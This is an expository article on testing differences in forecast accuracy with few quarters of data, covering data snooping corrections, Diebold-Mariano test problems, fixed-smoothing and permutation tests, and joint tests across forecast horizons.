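Measurement error raises both expected squared errors by 4, so the difference between them stays at 1. With absolute error, the ranking reverses even though A's forecast is perfect. Hoga and Dimitriadis proved that squared error and a related family of loss functions keep the expected difference unchanged, provided nobody could have predicted the measurement error from information available at the time. They urge extreme caution when ranking GDP forecasts by absolute error.

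The example uses very lopsided errors, and real revisions may have less effect. But economists who switch to absolute error to limit the influence of a few extreme quarters take on this other risk. Noise in the published figures also affects squared error in short samples, by making the average differential more erratic. Hoga and Dimitriadis compared SPF forecasts at different horizons and found that the advantage of the shorter horizons was clearer with later vintages of GDP than with earlier ones.

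### The best of many specifications

Suppose an economist tries K specifications, each exactly as accurate as the benchmark. Each test statistic follows a standard normal distribution, with positive values favouring the specification. A single statistic averages zero, but the largest of ten independent ones averages 1.54, and the largest of 100 averages 2.51. The last column shows the value the largest statistic must exceed to be significant in a one-sided 5 percent test that accounts for the search.

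| Specifications | Correlation between statistics | Average of the best | Chance the best exceeds 1.96 | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 2.5% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 | 22% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 6% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 | 92% | 3.28 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 11% | 2.37 |

Similar specifications tend to be lucky in the same quarters, so their statistics are correlated. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of ρ, the best one is on average √(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be if they were independent. Trying a hundred small variations on one regression is therefore far less likely to produce a large gain by chance than trying a hundred unrelated models. These figures assume that the benchmark is not nested in the specifications, since nesting changes the distribution of the statistics.

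Comparing many specifications can produce reversals even when all of them are equally accurate. If K equally accurate specifications are tested at two horizons, and the results at one horizon are unrelated to those at the other, the same specification ranks first at both only 1/K of the time. With ten specifications, the top-ranked one changes in 90 percent of cases.

Choosing the best of many specifications can also produce what looks like a real advantage that fades with the horizon. Suppose an economist tests 100 independent specifications whose predictors contain no information at either one or four quarters. The economist picks the best one at one quarter and then checks it at four quarters, where its statistic has a correlation of 0.3 with the first. On average, the chosen specification's statistic falls from 2.51 to 0.75, and about 22 percent of the time it does worse than the benchmark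 at four quarters. The economist might wrongly conclude that its predictors contain only short-term information.

### Correcting for search

Karagiannakis calls this problem data snooping and cites two tests designed for it, Halbert White's reality check (2000) and Peter Hansen's refinement (2005). Both assess whether the best specification beats the benchmark by more than would be expected by chance after a search of that size.

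For White's test, the economist calculates each specification's average gain over the benchmark and notes the largest. The economist then creates an artificial sample by drawing blocks of consecutive quarters at random, using the same quarters for every specification, and subtracts each specification's original average gain from its new one. After the subtraction, the specifications differ from the benchmark only by chance. The economist records the largest difference and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial samples in which the largest difference is at least as big as the largest gain in the real data.

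Drawing the same quarters for every specification preserves the correlation between specifications, so the test is automatically less strict when they are similar. Drawing those quarters in blocks also preserves correlation over time, but with 40 quarters and blocks of eight, each artificial sample contains only five blocks.

White's test treats even very poor specifications as if they were as good as the benchmark, so adding 90 bad models to ten reasonable ones can make it much harder for a good one to pass. Hansen's version greatly reduces the influence of specifications that are clearly worse than the benchmark. With 40 forecasts, those are the ones with a t-statistic below about −1.6. It also divides each average gain by its standard error, so that one erratic specification cannot dominate. If the statistics are independent and the 90 bad models drop out, the critical value falls from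 3.28 to about 2.57.

Karagiannakis used a related method, the model confidence set, which starts with all the models and removes the worst until those left are statistically indistinguishable. He set the significance level at 40 percent, which makes it much easier to remove models than the usual 5 or 10 percent. Even so, most of the models he tested survived at horizons longer than two quarters.

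No correction can account for specifications that the economist tried but did not report. Karagiannakis also notes that data snooping can occur between papers, when researchers try to improve on methods that earlier work found promising in the same data. Karagiannakis used the same public database of quarterly US indicators as Chu and Qureshi, so where their results agree, the evidence is less independent than it looks.

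### Nowcasts for the Bahamas

Saboin, Guerrero and Mazzocca (2026), in *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas*, tried even more combinations. They used 197 specifications, which differ in the number of variables, composite indices and lags, and estimated them with up to 11 methods at five stages of the data release calendar. This gave 9,290 estimates for each quarter. The test period was the nine quarters from 2022Q2 to 2024Q2.

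The table gives RMSEs in percentage points, averaged over the five stages, for specifications with five composite indices that differ only in the number of variables used to build the indices.

| Method | 35 variables | 47 variables | 57 variables | 85 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Neural network with memory (LSTM) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
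| Random forest | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.21 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The dynamic factor model, which summarises the variables in a few indices that evolve over time, beats the neural network in three columns and loses in the other. Random forest beats boosted trees in three columns and loses in the last. But the factor model and the neural network both beat the two tree-based methods in every column, so the larger differences remain when the variables change.

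At each stage, Saboin and colleagues discarded every combination with an RMSE above the median and averaged the rest, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. They report an average RMSE of 0.72 for the combinations they kept, compared with 1.01 for a specification they had designed by judgment.

That comparison is too favourable to the search, because they used the same nine quarters to discard combinations and to score the survivors. If all the combinations were equally accurate and their errors were independent and normal, keeping the better half would lower the average RMSE over nine quarters by about 19 percent through luck alone, or by about 8 percent if the errors instead had a correlation of 0.9. The reported difference is 29 percent.

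The 1.01 is also an average over all ten methods applied to the judgment-based specification, including two with errors above 1.7. The better half of those ten results averages 0.67, slightly below the 0.72 for the filtered search. Taking the better half is not quite the same as the search's filter, but most of the search's apparent advantage over human judgment may come from discarding its bad results while keeping those of the judgment-based specification.

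### Open reporting and fresh data

Many economists would reply that trying many specifications is good practice, since nobody knows beforehand which will work. The harm comes from reporting only the most accurate one. Saboin and colleagues publish the errors of their specifications for each method, so readers can see both the reversals and the effect of the filter.

Counting wins in such tables can still mislead. Karagiannakis entered six versions of random forest, and five are in the top 20 by absolute error. Those five results are not independent, and a researcher who entered only two versions could have had at most two in the top 20. The share of specifications in which a model wins shows how sensitive the ranking is to the choices the researcher included, but it is not the probability that the model is better.

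The other defence is to keep some data for a final comparison. An economist with 80 quarters could use the first 40 to choose among 100 specifications and the last 40 to test the winner once against the benchmark. If the winner was only lucky, its expected statistic in the second sample is zero, so the test needs no correction for the search. However, this leaves a much shorter sample for the final test, and the economist can't choose again if the winner fails.

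Past data also never provide a completely new test, because anyone designing a model today knows about the 2008 crisis and the pandemic and may choose predictors that would have helped. Forecasts published before the event, such as those in the SPF, avoid this problem because nobody can adjust them afterwards. But the economist who evaluates them still chooses the benchmark, the data vintage, the dates and the loss function.

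## What a test can detect with a few dozen quarters

Economists usually use the Diebold–Mariano (DM) test to check whether one model's lead at a given horizon could be due to chance. In short samples, the main problem is the test's standard error, √(V ÷ P), because economists have to estimate V, the long-run variance, from the same few dozen differentials.

### Why the variance estimate can be negative

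Forecasts made fewer than *h* quarters apart miss some of the same surprises. If they use all the available information, their errors are therefore correlated over at most *h* − 1 quarters. Diebold and Mariano used this to estimate V as

V̂ = c₀ + 2 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ₋₁)

where c₀ is the sample variance of *d*, and c₁, c₂ and so on are its sample covariances with its own value one quarter earlier, two quarters earlier and so on. At *h* = 1 only the ordinary variance remains. The SPF's current-quarter forecast counts as one step ahead in this formula.

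This estimate of the long-run variance can be negative, although the true value cannot. Suppose *d* is 4, −2, 3, −1, 4 and −2 in six quarters. Its average is 1, c₀ is 7.33 and c₁ is −5.67, so at *h* = 2 the estimate is 7.33 − 11.33 = −4. The standard error would be the square root of a negative number, so the test has no result.

The problem gets worse at longer horizons, where the formula includes more covariances. Deviations from a sample average sum to zero, so c₀ plus twice the sum of *all* the sample covariances is exactly zero. Each covariance added to the formula therefore tends to pull the estimate closer to zero, and sampling noise can push it below zero.

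Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often this happens. The table gives their results for two equally accurate forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated over time.

| Number of forecasts | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.4% | 27.5% | 42.2% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| 32 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 8.5% |
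| 64 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero and so automatically rejecting equal accuracy. With eight forecasts at *h* = 6, a 10 percent test using this rule rejected a true hypothesis 47 percent of the time. An economist with 40 quarters and horizons of up to a year will seldom get a negative estimate. They are more likely to get one that is positive but too small, with nothing to show that it is wrong.

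### The Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed the most common repair in 1997. They multiply the DM statistic by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) ÷ P]

and compare the result with a Student's t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution.

The factor offsets the average shortfall in V̂. If *d* is uncorrelated over time with variance σ², c₀ averages σ²(1 − 1/P), because the economist measures deviations from the sample mean and not from the true one. For the same reason the covariance at lag *j* averages −σ²(P − j)/P² when it should average zero. Adding these up gives the expression inside the square root, times σ². With P = 40 and *h* = 3, it is

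(40 + 1 − 6 + 6/40) ÷ 40 = 35.15 ÷ 40 = 0.879

so V̂ is on average 12 percent too small. The correction multiplies the statistic by √0.879 = 0.937. The 5 percent critical value also rises, from 1.96 to 2.02. An uncorrected statistic therefore has to exceed 2.16 to be significant.

Economists now apply the correction almost by habit. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts with Phillips curve forecasts, uses it with 204 to 208 observations. In samples of that size, the correction lowers the statistic by only about 1 percent at *h* = 3.

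In small samples the correction is not enough at longer horizons, because it removes the average error in V̂ only under one assumption about *d* and leaves most of the noise. Harvey and colleagues found that with 32 forecasts at *h* = 4, the corrected test rejected a true null hypothesis 15 percent of the time at a nominal 10 percent level, even when they counted every negative V̂ as a failure to reject.

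### Fixed-smoothing tests

Fixed-smoothing tests accept that V̂ will be noisy and raise the critical value to allow for it. The two main versions estimate V differently.

The Bartlett version gives the covariance at lag *j* a weight of 1 − j/M, so that nearby quarters count most and those M or more quarters apart count for nothing. These weights guarantee that the estimate is never negative. The number M is called the bandwidth. Shin and Schor use 1.3 × √P, rounded up, which is 9 for 40 quarters. Standard theory assumes that M becomes a negligible share of the sample as the sample grows, so that the error in V̂ disappears. The "fixed-b" theory instead holds the share b = M/P constant, so the error never disappears. The 5 percent critical value is then approximately

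1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

With M = 9 and P = 40, *b* is 0.225 and the critical value is 2.64.

The weighted periodogram version splits the movements of *d* into cycles of different lengths and averages the strength of the slowest ones. Slow swings make an average unreliable because a good spell for one model can last so long that nothing in the sample offsets it. With 40 quarters, the usual rule keeps three cycles, lasting 40, 20 and about 13 quarters. The variance estimate therefore uses only six numbers, the sizes of each cycle's sine and cosine parts. The statistic then follows a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, with a critical value of 2.45.

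Shin and Schor applied these and other versions of the test to the same 40 differentials. They compared the SPF's current-quarter forecasts of US output growth from 2007 to 2016 with a forecast of no change.

| Test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| With the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett weights, M = 4, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
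| Bartlett weights, M = 9, fixed-b critical value | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Weighted periodogram, three cycles | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| t-test on the averages of five eight-quarter blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

The third row shows that changing only the critical value can change the test's result. With M = 4, the fixed-b critical value is 2.26, so the same statistic of 2.24 would fall just short of it.

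Shin and Schor read the disagreement as a sign that the standard tests reject too easily, and they recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results. That is sound advice when nothing else is known about the two forecasts, but here there is other evidence. A no-change forecast of quarterly growth is known to be poor, and over the 30 years to 2016 the periodogram test rejects equal accuracy for the current quarter by a wide margin. The survey was very probably better in 2007–2016 as well, and the fixed-smoothing tests failed to detect the difference because 40 quarters contain too little information.

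The larger critical values would also make it harder to establish a lead like kernel ridge regression's in the US growth comparison. One quarter ahead, its 29 percent reduction in average squared error gave a DM statistic of 1.41. With the same noise, reaching the standard critical value of 1.96 would have required a reduction of about 41 percent, and reaching the fixed-b critical value for 51 quarters would have required about 53 percent.

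### The survey's record in three decades

Shin and Schor also reproduced the results of *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020), which tested the SPF against a no-change forecast in three separate decades. The table gives the weighted periodogram statistics for output growth. Positive values favour the survey. Bold marks significance at the 5 percent level, and italics mark significance at 10 percent only.

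| Period | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1996 | **4.01** | *2.01* | **2.72** | 1.55 | *2.38* |
| 1997–2006 | *2.04* | **2.71** | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 2007–2016 | *1.98* | 1.43 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All 30 years | **5.21** | **2.63** | *1.86* | 1.68 | *2.08* |

The survey was ahead in all 15 ten-year comparisons, but the original DM test rejects equal accuracy at the 5 percent level in only seven, and the periodogram and fixed-b tests each reject it in three. An economist who looked only at the 5 percent results would conclude that the survey was more accurate for the current quarter and two quarters ahead in the first decade, one quarter ahead in the second, and at no horizon in the third. Much of that variation is probably noise.

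Coroneo and Iacone concluded that the surveys' predictive ability was "partially spurious", based on all their results, which also cover inflation, unemployment, interest rates and the ECB's survey. For output growth, that seems too strong. The better tests do not support some of the original test's rejections, but with 40 quarters of data, this is weak evidence that the survey had no advantage.

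The ranking does reverse with the horizon for forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate. From 2007 to 2016, the survey beat the no-change forecast from the current quarter to three quarters ahead but lost to it four quarters ahead. The fixed-b statistic at four quarters is −0.46, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy. The Federal Reserve held short-term rates close to zero for most of those years, which made the no-change forecast unusually accurate. In 1987–1996, the same statistic was 2.63 in the survey's favour.

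The choice of bandwidth, M, can matter as much as the choice of decade, so Shin and Schor's software repeats the fixed-b test over a range of values of M. For unemployment four quarters ahead in 1987–1996, the test rejects at every value they tried. For output growth in the current quarter in 2007–2016, it rejects only when M is 3 or less, where it is most likely to reject by mistake.

### Size and power in simulations

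With real forecasts nobody knows which rejections are mistakes, so Shin and Schor also ran simulations, following a design by McCracken. One forecaster always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average of the last R observations. The true mean is slightly above zero, so the first forecaster is biased. At *h* = 1, with shocks of variance 1, this bias adds the square of the true mean to the first forecaster's average squared error, and estimation error adds 1/R to the second's. With R = 25, the two are equally accurate when the true mean is 0.2.

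Successive averages share most of their observations, so in this design *d* can be correlated over many more quarters than the *h* − 1 the original test allows for. The table shows how often 5 percent tests rejected equal accuracy when it was true. Each rate is an average over four window lengths from 25 to 175, with 5,000 simulations for each length.

| Test | P = 25, h = 1 | P = 25, h = 3 | P = 75, h = 1 | P = 75, h = 3 | P = 75, h = 12 |
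|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 6.5% | 12.0% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction | 4.8% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Bartlett, large M, normal critical value | 13.9% | 17.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Bartlett, large M, fixed-b critical value | 4.1% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

The last two rows use the same statistic. Using a large bandwidth without the larger critical value gives worse results than the original test in every column but the last. The original test's 16 percent is for forecasts three years ahead. At the horizons most economists compare, the original test's errors are modest with 75 quarters but not with 25.

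To measure power fairly, Shin and Schor first found the critical value at which each test would falsely reject exactly 5 percent of the time. They then made one forecaster better and counted rejections again. With 75 forecasts, the fixed-b test detected the difference 12.7 percent of the time at *h* = 1 and 9.7 percent at *h* = 3, compared with 80.6 and 75.4 percent with 1,000. With 25 forecasts, the corresponding results average 6.1 and 3.6 percent, about what a test would achieve by rejecting at random 5 percent of the time.

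These figures apply to a small difference in accuracy. The averaging forecaster used 25 observations when the true mean was low enough to require 75 or more, so at *h* = 1 its average squared error was about 3 percent above its rival's. Larger differences are easier to detect. The simulations cover one pair of simple forecasts and leave out recessions, fat tails and changes in relative accuracy. The results are consistent with the earlier calculation that detecting a 10 percent difference can take hundreds of quarters, but they do not give the test's power for any particular pair of models.

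Harvey and colleagues simulated much larger gaps. With 32 forecasts, they gave one model three times the error variance of the other, which is an RMSE ratio of 0.58. At *h* = 1, the corrected DM test at the 10 percent level detected this difference 68 percent of the time, and the weighted periodogram test 59 percent. At *h* = 6, the periodogram test detected it 58 percent of the time, and the corrected DM test 46 percent. They recommend the corrected DM test one step ahead and the periodogram test at longer horizons. In their simulations, *d* is uncorrelated over time at *h* = 1, which suits a test that uses only the ordinary variance. In Shin and Schor's simulations, *d* is correlated even one step ahead, and the fixed-b test had more power than the original test at *h* = 1. The choice of test should therefore depend on the correlation of *d* over time as well as the horizon.

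No test can make up for missing information. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves this for forecasts of extreme events, where only the rare misses show which forecast is better. When few misses are likely, every valid test has almost no power, and the DM test's additional rejections are errors. The same should hold for two growth models that differ only in recessions, if the sample contains just one recession. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, found that a well-known test of whether relative accuracy depends on current conditions can have the right size but typically has low power too.

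### When the benchmark's errors persist

Fixed-smoothing tests work well as long as the correlation in *d* fades quickly relative to the length of the sample. Coroneo and Iacone, in the later paper with the euro area inflation example, studied what happens when it does not. In their simulations, an outcome depends on a constant and a predictor, and φ is the correlation between the predictor and its previous value. One forecaster uses only the predictor, and the other uses only the constant. The table gives the rejection rates of a 5 percent fixed-b test with 50 forecasts. In the second row, the first forecaster's average squared error is 1 lower than the second's for every φ.

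| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 5% | 6% | 12% | 23% | 38% |
| First forecaster better | 82% | 48% | 9% | 16% | 34% |

The test's power falls sharply as φ rises to 0.8. It then appears to recover, but only because the test starts rejecting whether or not the forecasters differ. At φ = 0.95, a rejection is no evidence that they differ.

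Correlation over time explains only part of the loss of power. A more persistent predictor also has a larger variance, which makes *d* more variable. As φ increases from 0 to 0.8, the standard deviation of *d* rises from 2.4 to 5.8. This alone would reduce the ratio of the true gap to its standard error from 2.9 to 1.2, and the correlation reduces it further, to about 0.75.

The inflation example covers 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the autoregression's average squared error was 0.14, compared with 0.97 for the rolling-average benchmark and 1.42 for the constant benchmark. The 86 percent reduction relative to the rolling average is large, but the correlation between neighbouring values of *d* was 0.85. If the correlations beyond four quarters keep shrinking at the same rate as the first four, the 44 quarters provide about as much information on the average of *d* as five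 independent quarters would.

With three cycles, the periodogram statistic against the rolling average is 2.09, below the 5 percent critical value of 2.45. The statistic against the less accurate constant is 2.56, which is significant, although Coroneo and Iacone advise caution because *d* is especially persistent in that comparison. With two cycles, neither result is significant at 5 percent. Seven and eight quarters ahead, the rolling average becomes slightly more accurate than the autoregression, but the statistics are −0.13 and −0.44, so the reversal could easily be chance.

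Coroneo and Iacone suggest using a unit root test to check whether *d* tends to return to its mean before relying on the DM test. In the example, the unit root test fails to reject at short horizons, so it cannot rule out that *d* has no such tendency. But this test also has low power with 44 quarters, as they acknowledge when they interpret similar results for the forecast errors, so it can indicate a problem but not how serious it is.

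### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids estimating V altogether. Döhrn (2019), in *Comparing Forecast Accuracy in Small Samples*, proposes one for forecasts with very short records. If two forecasters are equally good, it should not matter which of them made which forecast. The economist therefore swaps their errors in some years but not in others, recalculates the difference in average error, and repeats this for every possible combination of swaps. Döhrn illustrates it with the absolute errors of two forecasters over five years:

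| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.18 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.32 |

Swapping the two forecasters' errors in a given year changes the sign of that year's difference. Five years allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Only three give an average difference of −0.32 or lower: the original, the one that swaps year 3 (−0.44), and the one that swaps years 3 and 5 (−0.36). The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in favour of forecaster 1, is therefore 3/32, or 9.4 percent. The two-sided value is 18.8 percent. Even if forecaster 1 had been more accurate every year, the two-sided value would have been 2/32, or 6.3 percent, so this test cannot produce a significant two-sided result at the 5 percent level with only five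 years.

Döhrn compared the power of the tests by drawing two independent sets of normal errors and adding a constant to one set. The errors had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, roughly that of the errors in winter forecasts of the next year's GDP growth. The table shows how large the constant had to be for one-sided 5 percent tests to reject equal accuracy 95 percent of the time.

| Number of forecasts | Permutation test, absolute errors | Permutation test, squared errors | DM test |
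|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 14 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The permutation tests detect smaller differences than the DM test, and in most of Döhrn's simulations they also reject a true null hypothesis less often. But the differences that either test can detect are very large. The results for absolute errors are consistent with Döhrn having added the constant to the size of each miss. With eight forecasts, a constant of 1.2 points would then give one forecaster an average miss of 2.0 points and the other 0.8. Adding 1.2 to errors that can be positive or negative would raise the average miss only from 0.8 to 1.3, and a test on eight forecasts would detect that less than half the time.

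A constant added to independent errors is also a poor model of how professional forecasters differ. Döhrn notes that their errors are usually highly correlated, which makes differences easier to detect, but the differences are also much smaller. Among eight forecasters of US growth for 2008 to 2018, he found average absolute errors between 0.45 and 0.72 points. In the permutation test on absolute errors, five of the 28 pairs differed significantly at the 10 percent level, when about three would be expected by chance.

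The test requires the two forecasters' errors to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them in any set of periods doesn't change the probability of any outcome. This is a stronger condition than equal average accuracy. Suppose A always has a squared error of 1, while B has a squared error of 0 in nine quarters out of ten and 10 in the tenth. Their expected losses are equal, but their errors are not exchangeable, because only B has large misses. The test may therefore reject because the patterns of errors differ, even if average accuracy does not.

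Overlapping forecasts also violate the condition, because they make *d* correlated over time. Runs of quarters then tend to favour the same model, but swapping each quarter separately breaks up those runs. As a result, the shuffled averages vary too little, and the real average looks more unusual than it is. With the correlations of 4/9 and 1/9 from the earlier example of three-quarter forecasts, a nominal 5 percent test would reject a true hypothesis about 18 percent of the time in a reasonably long sample. Döhrn's examples largely avoid this because they use one forecast a year.

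An economist with overlapping quarterly forecasts could swap neighbouring quarters together in blocks. In the same example, blocks of four quarters would lower the false rejection rate to about 7 percent. But forty quarters would give only ten blocks, and longer blocks, which preserve more of the correlation, would leave even fewer.

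## Whether to test each horizon separately or all together

Economists who forecast at several horizons usually run a separate DM test at each one. A model may then be significantly more accurate than its rival one quarter ahead but less accurate, though not significantly, two quarters ahead. Economists disagree about whether to judge each horizon separately or to treat the results together as one piece of evidence.

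Separate tests suit people who need a forecast for a particular date. A ministry preparing next year's budget gains little from a model that is best for the current quarter. In *Horizon confidence sets*, Fosten and Gutknecht (2021) argue that such users want the method that is most accurate at the horizon they need, even if another is better on average. If the economist chose the horizon before seeing the results, one ordinary test is enough.

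Quaedvlieg argues for joint tests. Policymakers often use the whole path of a forecast, and running several tests on the same data makes false findings more likely. If two models are equally accurate at three horizons and the results are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. With eight horizons it is 34 percent. Correlation between horizons lowers these figures.

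### The Bonferroni adjustment

The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. Three tests at 1.67 percent each therefore have at most a 5 percent chance of any false rejection, however the results are correlated. This Bonferroni adjustment raises the two-sided critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 for three horizons and to 2.73 for eight.

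Fosten and Gutknecht advise against the adjustment when there are many horizons, because it becomes too strict. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, recommend it for time series, partly because its strictness helps offset standard errors that tend to be too small when data are correlated over time. With three horizons the dispute hardly matters. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the exact critical value is 2.35.

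Adjusting for several horizons raises the critical value more when the economist also allows for the error in estimating the long-run variance. With 40 quarters, the weighted periodogram test has a critical value of 2.45 for one horizon, about 3.29 for three, and 3.71 for the five horizons in the SPF comparison with a no-change forecast. Of the three ten-year results that were significant in separate tests, only the current-quarter result for 1987–1996 exceeds 3.71.

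### Uniform and average superiority

Bonferroni treats each horizon as a separate question. Quaedvlieg instead proposes two definitions of what it means for model B to be better than model A over all horizons:

- Uniform superiority: B has the lower expected loss at every horizon. The test statistic is the smallest of the DM statistics.
- Average superiority: B has the lower weighted average of expected losses. The economist averages the loss differentials across horizons for each period and runs a DM test on that single series.

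A model with uniform superiority also has average superiority, but the converse isn't true, because a large lead at one horizon can make up for a deficit at another. The result of the average test therefore depends on how the horizons are weighted. Quaedvlieg weights them equally and notes that other weights suit users with other needs.

Averaging across horizons can also hide an advantage at short or long horizons. Pohle and colleagues compared forecasts of US growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from a model with coefficients that change over time and a version with fixed coefficients. They used 116 quarters and eight horizons. Over all variables and horizons together, the changing coefficients reduced squared error by 1.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from a 14 percent increase to an 18 percent reduction. One quarter ahead, the reduction was 13 percent and was significant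 even after a Bonferroni adjustment for all eight horizons. Errors are usually larger at long horizons, so those horizons probably dominated the total.

A test of the average across horizons still uses the same few periods. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) applies this test to eight horizons and 33 years of forecasts, after dropping every year with a missing forecast at any horizon. For GDP, the p-value is 19 percent with one estimate of the variance and about 5 percent with the others. For inflation, all the p-values are below 0.5 percent.

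### Direct and iterated forecasts at 23 horizons

Quaedvlieg applied his tests to the 170 monthly US series that Marcellino, Stock and Watson had used to compare direct and iterated forecasts. They had reported four horizons, while he used all 23 from 2 to 24 months.

Testing each horizon separately gave erratic results. With four lags, the DM test favoured iterated forecasts for almost 50 percent of the series at 19 months but closer to 30 percent at 20 months. For the earnings of production workers, direct forecasts beat iterated forecasts at 17 of the 23 horizons, but only six of the 23 differences were significant.

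The joint tests gave steadier results. Over all 23 horizons, the average test favoured iterated forecasts for 50 to 70 percent of the series, depending on how Quaedvlieg chose the lags, and the uniform test did so for about 20 percent. The tests seldom favoured direct forecasts more often than chance would explain. He concluded that incoherent patterns across horizons come mostly from sampling error combined with the low power of each separate test.

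This argument is convincing when the more accurate method changes several times across horizons. Forecasts 19 and 20 months ahead use almost the same information and miss many of the same shocks, so it is hard to think of an economic reason why one method would be better at 19 months but not at 20. The argument is much weaker when the lead changes only once, and Quaedvlieg himself describes one model leading at short horizons and the other at long ones as a consistent story. Most reversals in quarterly studies involve only three or four horizons, so economists often can't tell which of these patterns they have.

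His evidence for iterated forecasts is stronger than the original study's partly because of joint testing, but some of the difference probably comes from his estimation window. His tests do not allow expanding windows, so he estimated every equation on the latest 120 months, and short samples favour iterated forecasts. A direct equation for 24 months ahead loses up to 24 of those months because the outcomes for the most recent starting points are not yet known.

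### The dispute over the uniform test

The smallest of several statistics tends to be low even when B is no worse than A at any horizon, so Quaedvlieg replaces the usual one-sided critical value of 1.645 with a lower one. He computes it with a block bootstrap like the one in White's reality check, keeping all the horizons of each period together. The bootstrap draws artificial samples from data adjusted so that the two models are equally accurate at every horizon, and the critical value is the level that the smallest statistic exceeds in 5 percent of those samples. With many horizons the critical value can be negative, and B can then pass the test for uniform superiority even though it did worse than A at some horizons in the actual sample.

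*Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited* (Monschang, Trede and Wilfling, 2023) showed that this critical value is too low. B is not uniformly superior if it is no better than A at even one horizon. It could equal A at that horizon and be far better at all the others, but the bootstrap assumes that the models are equal at every horizon.

In that case the other DM statistics are large, so the smallest is almost always the one for the horizon at which the models are equal. That statistic follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645 five percent of the time. Monschang and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the test rejects no more often in any other case where B is not uniformly superior. The correct critical value is therefore 1.645, however many horizons there are.

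The next table shows how big the problem is in large samples. The critical values are those the bootstrap would give if the DM statistics had the stated correlation. The error rates are for a model that is as accurate as its rival at one horizon and far more accurate at all the others.

| Number of horizons | Critical value, correlation 0 | False rejections | Critical value, correlation 0.5 | False rejections |
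|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% | 1.64 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 37% | 0.84 | 20% |
| 8 | −0.49 | 69% | 0.34 | 37% |
| 20 | −1.08 | 86% | −0.02 | 51% |

Simulations by Monschang and colleagues, with 1,000 independent observations and up to 20 horizons, show the same pattern. When the models were equal at a single horizon, the test with the normal critical value wrongly rejected 5 percent of the time, while the bootstrap test's error rate rose steeply with the number of horizons. In the ten-horizon cases they tried, the bootstrap test had the right error rate only when the models were equal at all ten.

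Their simulated gaps are much larger than a few dozen quarters would produce, and smaller gaps cause fewer false rejections. With three independent horizons, if B's expected DM statistics are only 1 at the two horizons where it is better, the false rejection rate is about 21 percent instead of 37 percent. But the problem also appears in Quaedvlieg's own simulations, where the gaps are moderate. In one of them, B was slightly worse at the shortest of 20 horizons and better at the rest, so it was not uniformly superior. With 250 observations, his 5 percent test still rejected in favor of B's uniform superiority 20 percent of the time.

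*forecastdom*, a software package that includes the bootstrap test, has an example with 20 horizons and 1,000 observations. The smallest statistic is 0.08, so the two models were practically equal at one horizon. The bootstrap p-value is still 0.024, so the result counts as uniform superiority. The normal distribution would give a p-value of 0.47.

According to the package's documentation, the null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as good as its rival at every horizon. The bootstrap critical value is valid for this hypothesis because, of all the cases it allows, equal accuracy at every horizon is the most likely to produce a false rejection. But rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the rival is better at one or more horizons. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) tests for this weaker result by searching all months and horizons for any stretch in which a new forecast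 beats the benchmark. Quaedvlieg's rejections for about 20 percent of the series can likewise be read as evidence that iterated forecasts are better at one or more horizons.

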